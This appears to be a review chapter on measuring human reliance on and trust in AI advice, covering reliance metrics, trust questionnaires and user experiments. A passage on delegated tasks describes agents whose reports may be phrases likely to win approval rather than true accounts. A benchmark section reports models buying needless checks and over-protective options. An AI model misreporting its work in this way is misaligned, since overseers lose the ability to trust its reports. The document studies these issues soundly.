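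Her relative AI reliance of 0.75 is not evidence of good judgement, because she also switched in 9 of the 12 cases where the AI was wrong, which is again 75 per cent. She was as likely to accept bad advice as good, and switching at random 75 per cent of the time would have given her the same scores on average. This is easy to miss because relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance each seem to measure a skill. They are evidence that a person can tell right advice from wrong only when they add up to more than 1, and hers, at 0.75 and 0.25, add up to exactly 1.

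The same check suggests a different reading of the hotel review experiment. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 29.6 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 71.9 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to the AI's verdict about 30 per cent of the time when it was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong, so they seem mostly to have ignored it. Among participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI, the switching rates were 39 and 31 per cent, a somewhat better sign that they could tell right advice from wrong.

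A single overall score is even easier to misread. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Similarly, the doctor could raise her accuracy by five points by always agreeing with the AI.

Campagner and colleagues object to Schemmer's ratios on statistical grounds, because each uses only part of the data. The doctor's self-reliance score rests on 12 scans. In the hotel experiment, each participant got wrong advice on only eight reviews and had probably judged about four of them correctly, so one change of mind could move a person's score by 25 points. Odds ratios do not really solve this, because although the formula includes all 100 scans, the doctor's automation bias still depends on the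 same nine switches and three refusals.

The dominance measures add information that a simple count of agreement lacks. Campagner and colleagues applied them to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's up to 81 per cent of the time. But in the study of MRI scans, self-anchoring bias was 6.94, which means clinicians who started out wrong mostly stayed wrong even when the AI was right.

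### When the user cannot tell

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The doctor fails this test, with 75 right answers against the AI's 80. Her best policy depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. *Systematic* errors follow a pattern that she might learn, such as a weakness with blurred images, while *random* errors have no pattern. If all the AI's errors are random, she should follow it every time, because it is more accurate than she is.

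That policy would give her 80 right answers and a relative self-reliance of zero. Under the traditional view, she would have over-relied every time the advice was wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) avoids this conflict by splitting appropriate reliance in two. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person's choice was sensible given what they could know at the time. If a doctor follows an AI that is more accurate than she is and whose errors she cannot detect, her reliance is always appropriate in the strategy-graded sense, even when the AI is wrong and her reliance is inappropriate in the outcome-graded sense.

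Guo and colleagues calculate how well a sensible strategy would score by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. The *rational baseline* is the best score from either always keeping the person's first answer or always following the AI, which is 80 here. The *rational benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing case by case. It is 92 if the scans contain enough information to tell who is right every time.

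The *reliance level* is how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree. The doctor did so 33 times out of 44, and the ideal decision-maker would have done so 32 times, so she relied on the AI almost the right amount. Someone with perfect discrimination who had to side with the AI 33 times would do so on the 32 scans where only the AI was right, make one mistake, and score 91. So one of the 17 points the doctor lost is *reliance loss*, from siding with the AI too often. The other 16 are *discrimination loss*, from siding with it on the wrong scans, so training her to be more sceptical of AI in general would hardly help.

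Now suppose nothing in the scans reveals the AI's mistakes. The benchmark falls to 80, and the ideal decision-maker sides with the AI all 44 times, so the doctor's siding with it 33 times is under-reliance. The same decisions can therefore show slightly too much reliance or far too little, depending on what she could have known.

This helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on the advice too little. Yet when researchers count the mistakes, they often find that the main problem is accepting wrong advice. The doctor also does worse than the AI, yet she accepts wrong advice more often (nine times) than she rejects right advice (eight times).

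In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues using questions from a law school admission test, participants sided with the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have. Guo and colleagues calculated that this lowered their performance only slightly, and that most of their shortfall came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

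Guo and colleagues also measure losses by what is at stake. Choosing the wrong adviser matters little if both were about equally likely to be right, but it counts the same in the usual scores as ignoring a far better adviser.

The method is weakest at estimating what a person could have known. When every case is a different text, researchers cannot observe how often each adviser is right on similar cases. The main reanalysis used an upper limit on what a person could have known, by assuming that each text revealed who was right. A more cautious estimate, which grouped similar cases, led to the same conclusions, but some of the discrimination loss may still come from differences that no real participant could have spotted.

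People are better at telling right advice from wrong when they can check it. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI system reports a way through a maze. If it highlights the path, a person can trace it much faster than she could solve the maze. They argue that explanations improve decisions only as far as they allow this kind of checking, and that most do not. A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can list the factors it used, but the list does not let a judge verify the prediction. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes this, arguing that an explanation can carry useful information without proving anything. If a system's mistakes tend to come with a certain kind of explanation, someone who has learned the pattern can be more careful when she sees that kind of explanation.

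Checking also has a cost. Suppose a wrong answer would cost the tenant £200, and a check that always catches mistakes takes time worth £15 to her. If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, skipping the check costs her £20 on average, so she should check. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, skipping the check costs only £10 on average, so she should accept its answers unchecked, even though about one in twenty will be wrong.

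### Open-ended answers

These measures need a first answer, a piece of advice to accept or reject, and a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had mostly used them for classification tasks, such as sorting genuine reviews from fake ones. Much of what people ask AI assistants to do is not classification.

When the tenant asks her assistant to draft a letter to her landlord, she has no draft of her own to compare it with. She may delete one of the letter's dozen claims, reword another and keep the rest. Researchers could score her decisions claim by claim, but then a letter with no false claims would get full marks even if it left out the deadline for returning the deposit. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with essays. Student and AI produce the text together over many exchanges, with no single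 recommendation to accept and no simple test of whether the result is correct.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no right answer. It also cites research showing that people look less closely at an AI system's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. For example, a woman who already wants to leave her job may accept a poor argument for leaving it. Studies that follow the appropriateness view would exclude her case from their data because she and the AI agreed from the start.

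Advice can also change what people think without them deciding to accept it. The International AI Safety Report describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions shifted towards those the chatbot suggested.

Even a long series of good decisions to accept advice can do harm. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular case, from *overdependence*, a habit of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning. A student who accepts only correct suggestions never over-relies, but after three years she may be unable to write an essay alone.

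One response is to ask whether the user had good grounds for what she did instead of whether the answer was right. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) does this by setting out when someone has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, verify it, contest it or withhold reliance. This approach is close to strategy-graded reliance and can apply to a letter as well as a diagnosis. The paper provides a standard but not a measure, so researchers would still have to find out what grounds a person had.

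### Delegated tasks

When an AI agent does a task for someone, she often has no answer of her own to fall back on and can only approve or reject what it proposes or has already done. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that many forms of human oversight check only for this approval, which a person can give without understanding anything. For instance, some coding agents ask a programmer to allow a command whose consequences she can't realistically work out in time. If she allows 100 commands without reading them and 98 are harmless, she has made the right decision 98 times.

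The agent's own reports may not help her. An agent might report that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one, which could be a true account of a sound choice or just a phrase likely to win approval. Lumbroso proposes that agents record, with each important choice, the condition under which they would have chosen differently. The agent might add that it kept the newer version because the older one still referred to a part of the program that no longer existed, which another person could check by opening the older file.

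An agent could invent such a condition, but readers could check it and find it false, whereas a bare report gives them nothing to check. Lumbroso also suggests testing whether a second reader can use the whole record to predict what the agent would do if circumstances changed. The evidence that this is practical is mainly episodes from Lumbroso's own work, offered as illustrations rather than controlled tests. Still, researchers could use the prediction test to study delegated tasks, because a programmer who approves an agent's work may not be able to predict when the agent would act differently.

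### Language models that rely on others

AI agents also hand work to people and to each other, so they too have to decide when to accept the work they get back. Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven language models on this in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check, help the partner or take over. Each scenario states how the partners behave and what everything costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost, including its effect on later decisions.

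| Model | Best choice, average over task types | Best choice at all three steps | Chose to learn when learning paid off (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

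GPT-5.6 Sol came close to ideal reliance. The other models made errors that a test of only whether they respond to evidence would have missed. Chu and Huang gave each model 36 pairs of histories, and the two histories in each pair differed in what had happened with a partner or how the partner worked. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its choice in every pair, but it made the best choice for both histories in only 86 per cent of pairs. In one pair, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and move to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after success and a still more protective one after failure. They were right to choose more protection after failure, but they chose more than they needed both times.

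Most of the models also paid for checks they did not need. In 32 scenarios the best first step was to skip checking, but Sonnet bought a check in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. In one scenario, a test of a junior researcher's work cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046, yet every model except Sol bought it. Of the 108 unnecessary checks the models bought, 61 would have had no value even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision.

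Models that check more are not necessarily better at judging when to learn about a partner. In 15 scenarios, a model could lower its total cost by accepting a slightly higher cost at first to find out how good a partner was. In one, two advisers each proposed a route. Reserving both routes cost slightly less at first but revealed only whether at least one had worked. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both, although relying on one adviser would have shown whether that adviser was any good and had a lower expected total cost (8.68 against 9.28).

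Chu and Huang compared seven of these scenarios with versions in which a model could buy the same kind of information as a separate audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times but never chose the division of work that would have taught it about its partner, so it did not simply undervalue information. Operators make a similar mistake when they run a pump by hand and so never learn how well the automatic controller works.

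A model can choose badly even when it does not have to work out how reliable its partner is. Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

Chu and Huang compared the models with a mathematical ideal, so the scores do not show whether people would do better. The scenarios also state how partners behave and how serious each mistake would be. An agent reading another agent's report on a real task would have to estimate both.

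## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot tell whether a patient trusted an AI assistant just by recording which of its answers she followed. They usually have to ask her. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires.

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues found in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) that custom scales, which researchers write themselves, were the most common measure of trust in automation. Many of these scales consisted of one question about how much the participant trusted the system. One question is quick, but researchers can't tell from it what each participant meant by trust.

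### Four questionnaires

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire, which measures trust in automation in general. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar wrote theirs for the made-up legal advice website in their 2002 study. Choung and colleagues (2023) combined ideas about trust in people and trust in technology into a scale for AI. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Human-AI Trust Scale for systems such as chatbots.

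| Questionnaire | Items | Dimensions | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues (2000) | 12 | One, running from distrust to trust | "I am confident in the system" |
| McKnight and colleagues (2002), trusting beliefs | 11 | Competence, benevolence, integrity | "LegalAdvice.com is competent and effective in providing legal advice" |
| Choung and colleagues (2023) | 11 | Functionality trust, human-like trust | The named AI "is likely reliable" |
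| Human-AI Trust Scale (2025) | 22 | Affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, perceived risk | "AI is my close friend" |

Jian and colleagues chose their statements by grouping words that people connect with trust in machines. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive", express distrust. Many researchers reverse the answers to these five and then average all twelve into one score. The statements express different steps between belief and behaviour. "The system is reliable" is a belief about the system, while "I can trust the system" is closer to the attitude of trust.

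The McKnight items name the website, so researchers studying anything else have to reword them. Choung and colleagues started from three pairs of beliefs, each matching a trait of people with a trait of technology, such as integrity with reliability. Based on their data, they merged benevolence and integrity into *human-like trust* and kept competence separate as *functionality trust*.

### Factors, consistency and invariance

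Researchers mainly use *factor analysis* to decide which statements belong together. Suppose 500 patients rate an assistant on ten statements. Those who call it reliable nearly always call it competent too, but their answers about whether it feels like a friend follow a different pattern. The simplest explanation is that two underlying attitudes, or *factors*, produced the answers. Factor analysis looks for a small number of factors that would explain the correlations between answers, and calculates how strongly each statement is related to each factor.

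In *exploratory* factor analysis, researchers use the data to find a grouping. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, they specify a grouping in advance and test how well it fits, preferably with new people. Sun and colleagues did both. They started with 72 statements, 63 from existing questionnaires and nine from interviews and focus groups. Answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States suggested four factors, and they cut the list to 22 statements. The same four factors then fitted the answers of another 1,426 people well. Researchers choose a factor's name, such as "affective trust", by reading its statements rather than from the statistics.

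*Internal consistency* is how closely the answers to a set of statements agree. Its usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, depends roughly on the number of statements, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

*alpha = k r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) r]*

Twelve statements with an average correlation of 0.57 have an alpha of 0.94, which researchers consider excellent. Three statements need an average correlation of 0.84 to reach the same alpha. A high alpha means that the answers are correlated, but not that they measure trust, since three ways of asking whether an assistant is friendly would also have a high alpha.

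*Measurement invariance* means that a questionnaire works the same way for different groups. Suppose a Chinese user and an American user trust an assistant equally, but the American is more reluctant to call any software a friend. She would score lower without trusting it less. Researchers therefore check whether the same factors appear in both groups, whether each statement is as closely tied to its factor in one group as in the other, and whether people with equal trust give equal answers.

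The Human-AI Trust Scale passed the first two checks between China and the United States but only partly passed the third. Sun and colleagues found that Chinese participants were more likely to belong to the group with the highest trust. Some of that difference may come from how people in the two countries respond to the statements.

Sun and colleagues identified these groups by sorting the 1,426 people according to their pattern of scores on the four factors.

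| User profile | Share | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Spectrum Low-Risk Trusters | 53.7% | High trust of every kind, low perceived risk |
| Moderate Trusters | 24.7% | Moderate on all four factors |
| Uncertain Distrusters | 7.4% | Moderate competence trust, low on affective trust and on benevolence and integrity |
| Rational Trusters | 6.0% | High on competence and on benevolence and integrity, but emotionally distant |
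| Full-Spectrum Distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust of every kind, high perceived risk |
| Full-Spectrum High-Risk Trusters | 3.7% | High trust of every kind, high perceived risk |

The participants came from online survey panels and had all used generative AI, so these shares are not estimates for the general public.

### Testing the twelve-item scale on AI

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the trust scale by Jian and colleagues works for AI. In the first study, 270 Americans each read about one of three AI systems that had performed either well or badly: a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans, or a medical diagnosis app. The medical app's average trust score was 4.66 out of 7 when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly.

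A second study with another 270 people varied the phone assistant's integrity instead. In one version, it put companies that had paid for the position at the top of its list without telling the customer. Trust averaged 2.83 for this assistant and 5.09 for an honest one. The scale therefore responds to both performance and integrity.

People with a general tendency to trust machines mostly gave higher trust scores, at least to systems that had behaved well. A general tendency to trust other people made little difference in most comparisons, which supports the earlier doubt about whether trust in people extends to software.

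Twelve statements are too many to ask someone to rate repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues made a short form with three statements. These cover the respondent's confidence in the assistant, the assistant's reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. The short form had an alpha of 0.97, so the answers to the three statements were almost interchangeable.

Two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, used the phone assistant to compare the short form with the full scale. When the assistant's performance varied, the good version averaged 5.22 and the bad version 2.66 on the short form, compared with 5.05 and 3.45 on the full scale. The short form separates good from bad at least as clearly as the full scale. But the bad version scored about 0.8 points lower on the short form, so researchers should not compare a score on one form with a score on the other.

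None of the three statements mentions honesty or harm. The honest assistant still scored 5.30 on the short form and the dishonest one 2.92, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign that the form detects integrity. But the dishonest assistant had also led the customer to a more expensive plan than she needed, so participants may have marked it down for the bad result. A stricter test would use an assistant that hides its sponsors but still recommends the best plan.

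### Whether distrust is a separate factor

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because ratings of the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated (about −0.95). Later studies have not supported treating them this way. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes a 2008 analysis by Spain and colleagues in which the questionnaire's twelve statements formed two related factors, one for trust and one for distrust.

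Scharowski and colleagues repeated the test for AI with 1,485 Americans. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car, with one system working properly and the other failing. The failing chatbot said, for example, that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A single factor fitted the ratings poorly. Two fitted better, though one of the main measures of fit was still outside the desired range. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, which would be odd if trust and distrust were simple opposites.

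Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against using a single overall score. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but kept the single score, partly because the whole scale has a high alpha. That is a weak reason, since twelve statements that form two correlated groups can still have a high alpha.

Both teams acknowledge that the second factor may come from the wording. All the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly. The distrust statements are also mostly about deception and harm, while most of the others are about performance. But this difference in content is probably not the whole explanation, because in McGrath and colleagues' first study, "The system has integrity" grouped with the statements about performance, not with those about deception.

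Researchers could test the wording explanation by adding a statement such as "The system is not reliable", which expresses a lack of trust but not suspicion. If answers to it group with answers to "The system is deceptive" rather than being the opposite of answers to "The system is reliable", the wording is probably the cause.

The dispute matters because a single low score could come from either a patient who knows nothing about an assistant or one who suspects it of selling her data. Information about the assistant could help the first patient, but the second needs evidence about the company.

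It is less clear that people both trust and distrust the same thing. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who relies on a chatbot for poems but always checks its scientific references. This person trusts one function and distrusts another, which an ordinary scale could measure if researchers asked about each function separately. Sun and colleagues' Full-Spectrum High-Risk Trusters come closer to trusting and distrusting the same thing, since four of the five statements in the perceived risk factor are distrust statements from Jian and colleagues' scale. But there were only about 53 people in this group, and some may agree with most statements regardless of content.

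### Benevolence, integrity and borrowed wording

Questionnaire answers about AI do not always separate integrity from benevolence, although in theory an adviser can be honest without caring about the person she advises. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, gave Choung and colleagues' items to 403 Americans. Benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.966, so close to 1 that the researchers merged them. However, the participants had not yet used the chatbot and had read only a short description praising its technology, which gave them little basis for judging its integrity and benevolence separately.

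In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), two of the benevolence items and both integrity items grouped mostly with the competence items. The researchers dropped these four and kept ten. This made the questionnaire tidier, but less able to identify users who think an assistant is accurate yet dishonest.

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) provides a counterexample. In this study of an AI assistant built into an online platform, benevolence and integrity correlated at only 0.617, slightly less than integrity and ability, at 0.670. Whether users separate benevolence from integrity probably depends on the product, how well they know it, and the exact statements in the questionnaire.

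Rewriting a questionnaire can also change what it measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the wording of validated trust questionnaires, and researchers rarely validate the new version. Even replacing "the system" with "the AI" may change people's answers, because they judge a technology differently depending on what it is called.

A statement can lose most of its original meaning when its subject changes greatly. The Human-AI Trust Scale includes statements adapted from research on trust between people, such as that the AI would not criticise the user in front of others. Someone who agrees with this about a friend is expressing confidence in the friend's loyalty, but they might agree with it about a chatbot only because the chatbot never meets their friends.

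### Trust, dependency and literacy

Some trust questionnaires overlap with questionnaires about other concepts. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, ratings of trust and ratings of how humanlike the system seemed passed the usual test for separate concepts but failed a stricter one. If a study using such measures found that people trust humanlike systems more, the overlap could explain part of the result.

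Dependency is another source of confusion. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) lists several dependency questionnaires of 6 to 18 items. Most adapt ideas from addiction research, such as withdrawal and loss of control. The Spanish scale has six items on *instrumental* dependency, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and six on *relationship* dependency, such as treating the model as "a genuine companion". Among 386 Spanish users, those who considered their main language model more trustworthy scored higher on both kinds.

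Trust may lead to dependency, but some of the correlations between them could arise because the questionnaires overlap. Agreeing that "AI is my close friend" raises a person's trust score on Sun and colleagues' scale, and treating a model as a genuine companion raises their score on the dependency scale. A study that used both scales would find a correlation partly because it had asked nearly the same question twice. Sun and colleagues report a correlation of 0.38 between trust and how addicted people felt, and count it as support for their scale. The correlation could equally be a sign that the scale measures attachment as well as trust.

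They also report a correlation of 0.59 between trust and *AI literacy*, the knowledge and skill needed to use AI well. But participants rated their own literacy. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that compared such self-ratings with test results and found an average correlation of 0.055. All three came from one research programme, so the figure is tentative. Even so, the 0.59 correlation is better evidence that people who trust AI think they use it well than that they know more about it. Verí also describes a study of 800 Israeli adults in which people who scored higher on some parts of a knowledge test trusted generative AI less.

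### How well scores predict behaviour

The best results concern intentions. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, trust scores and a few other variables together accounted for at least 70 per cent of the variation in people's intention to use the AI, though no participant actually followed or rejected any advice. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because participants rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" minutes after rating their confidence in the same imaginary product. The researchers also chose the short form's three statements partly because they correlated closely with intentions.

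Evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Kohn and colleagues note that reliance does not always change when trust does, for instance because the person is confident in her own skill. They considered it impractical to compare trust measures directly in numerical terms, since the measures differ in purpose, timing and the part of trust they capture. An average correlation between trust and behaviour across such studies would combine many different relationships, so a researcher could not use it to predict what to expect from one questionnaire in one setting.

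Liu and colleagues' study shows that a chatbot can score higher on trust without being more persuasive. Participants debated with a chatbot that the researchers presented as either American or Chinese, though the model was the same. They reported more human-like trust in the "American" chatbot beforehand, but it changed their opinions no more than the "Chinese" one did. When the chatbot was supposedly Chinese and the topic was political, people with more functionality trust changed their minds more, and people with more human-like trust changed them less. When it was supposedly American and the topic was not political, neither kind of trust predicted opinion change. Changing an opinion is different from relying on advice, so the study is only indirect evidence about reliance.

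A recent rating of a particular assistant should predict reliance on it better than a person's general propensity to trust, because the effect of that propensity weakens as people gain experience. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which general propensity to trust did not predict people's reliance on AI. Its own experiment related the trust people reported at the end of one problem to whether they switched to the AI's answer on the next.

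Some researchers treat behaviour as trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that software engineering articles rarely define trust, and that research on AI assistants often equates it with how likely programmers are to accept generated code. Some of these articles have co-authors at companies that sell such tools. But a programmer may accept code without trusting it, because a deadline is near, or may accept it and then test every line. Baltes and colleagues add that a high acceptance rate is not necessarily good, since the code may be insecure.

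### Choosing measures for a medical question assistant

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether patients trust an AI assistant that answers medical questions, and whether they follow its advice when they should. It recruits 200 volunteers and gives each 24 written cases about imaginary patients, so that nobody acts on bad advice about their own health. For each case, the volunteer decides whether the patient needs to see a doctor that day, reads the assistant's answer and decides again. The assistant is right in 18 cases and wrong in six.

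The three-item short form suits this study because the volunteers can answer it several times. They would complete it before the first case, to measure initial trust, and again after every six cases. Each rating should come before the decisions it is meant to predict, because following the assistant may raise reported trust. Repeated questions about trust could also make people more watchful, so another group should answer only at the end.

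After the last case, everyone would complete the full twelve-item scale, with trust and distrust scored separately. The Human-AI Trust Scale would be a poor fit because few people will regard an assistant as a close friend after an hour. If the hospital also wants to know whether patients think the assistant favours certain drug companies, it should add Choung and colleagues' human-like trust items, since the short form does not cover motives.

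For behaviour, the hospital should record how often volunteers switch to the assistant's answer when they first disagreed with it, separately for right and wrong advice. It should also record whether they open the sources the assistant cites. Each volunteer sees only six wrong answers, however, so one person's score on these will be unreliable, and this weakens any correlation with trust:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust score × reliability of the behaviour score)*

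If the true correlation is 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.97 and 0.40, the hospital will observe a correlation of about 0.31. A low observed correlation would therefore be weak evidence that trust has little influence on what patients do.

The hospital could randomly assign volunteers to two versions of the assistant and compare the trust scores. It could also check whether volunteers with high scores switch more often after both right and wrong advice. If they do, trust makes them more willing to follow the assistant but no better at judging its advice.

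The scores would not show whether patients trust the assistant too much, since nobody can compare a seven-point rating directly with the assistant's accuracy. To find out, the hospital would have to ask patients how many of 100 similar answers they expect to be right. The scores also would not show what a patient would do at home with chest pain and no doctor to ask.

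## What experiments with AI assistants show

To test whether people's trust in an AI assistant follows the quality of its answers, researchers choose answers they know to be right or wrong, show them to people, and record which ones people accept. In the experiments so far, people have accepted many wrong answers. Most remedies have changed how readily people accept answers in general, and few have made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

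### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

AI assistants answer almost any question, including ones their users would otherwise leave blank. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how this affects people who do not know the answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model got wrong almost every time.

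In an experiment with 314 people, those without an AI model declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult one declined 6 per cent. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored wrong answers instead of live responses. This time, people without the model declined 44 per cent of the questions, and those shown the stored answers declined 3 per cent.

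The other experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results for 843 people. Those who could gain or lose money saw these rules again at every question. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
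|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The share of right answers also fell from 28 to 11 per cent, so some of the wrong answers must have come from people who would otherwise have answered correctly, not only from people who would have declined. With money at stake, participants did slightly better, consulting the model on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and getting more right. But at these rates, a typical participant with access to the model would have lost about 36 cents, compared with 3 cents for one without it and nothing for one who declined every question.

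Access to the model also made people more confident. When 812 people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, the average was 30 without the model and 76 with it. The difference was slightly smaller when money was at stake, with averages of 38 and 74. In another experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. With no money at stake, participants who saw the advice declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, while those who did not see it declined 35 per cent.

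Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment rules out the possibility that people who stopped saying "I don't know" were making good use of it, as they might have been if it had usually been right. They failed to notice that its answers were not helping them.

Their behaviour may still have been sensible given what they knew. Under the payment rules, anyone who thought the model was more likely to be right than wrong should have used its answer, and most people's experience of assistants would support that belief. The experiments also cannot show whether participants would have accepted right advice more readily than wrong advice, because participants saw almost no right advice. The results do not show that assistants make people less accurate in general, either. Marcoccia and colleagues tried some of the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed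 on the hardest question but often got the others right. With one of those models, declining less often might have been an improvement.

None of these experiments included a group that got wrong answers from a person or a web page, so the effect may come from having any ready answer rather than from trust in AI.

### False health claims from a chatty assistant

People also ask assistants about their health, where mistakes can do more harm than mistakes about film costumes. In *Chat but Verify*, Mengqi Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant. (A different Liao wrote with Sundar about trustworthiness cues.) Each participant sent one question from a list and received false information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one of the claims was that ginger can be more effective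 than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, seemingly because the style made them less likely to think of the assistant as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. Two of the earlier experiments on friendly or humanlike design found no such gain in trust, perhaps because their participants had longer conversations on which to base their judgements.

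The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some participants could not check it, some saw only a small warning icon, some could click a button to check it, and some had to click the button before continuing. The icon did not lower trust. Only people who clicked the button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it. Where clicking was optional, people who already had doubts may have been more likely to click, so the checking may not have caused all of their scepticism. Every answer was false, so becoming more sceptical was always the right response, and the experiment could not show whether checking also reassures people when an answer is true.

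### Warnings about health advice

Companies commonly warn users with a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that line with a series of cards, each of which described a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with it. Of 500 American adults, 116 saw only the usual line and 384 read the cards. Some cards covered risks of language models in general, and others covered risks in health care. Some participants also read about how language models work. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2, and rated their trust on a five-point scale adapted from the 2002 questionnaire about the legal advice website.

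Trust averaged 2.73 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had not (*d* = −0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards did, while explaining how the models work had no clear effect. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health questions. Their confidence rating was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, many participants said they would be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

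Zhou and colleagues present the cards as a way to correct miscalibrated trust. Their main evidence is that, without the cards, people who did worst on a two-question test of AI knowledge trusted AI most, and that the cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. This is suggestive, but better-informed people can also trust AI too much or too little. The researchers did not compare anyone's trust with the accuracy of the answers, so they cannot tell whether a trust score of 2.73 is closer to the right level than 3.13. The drop in trust is also unsurprising, since people had just read a series of examples in which AI failed.

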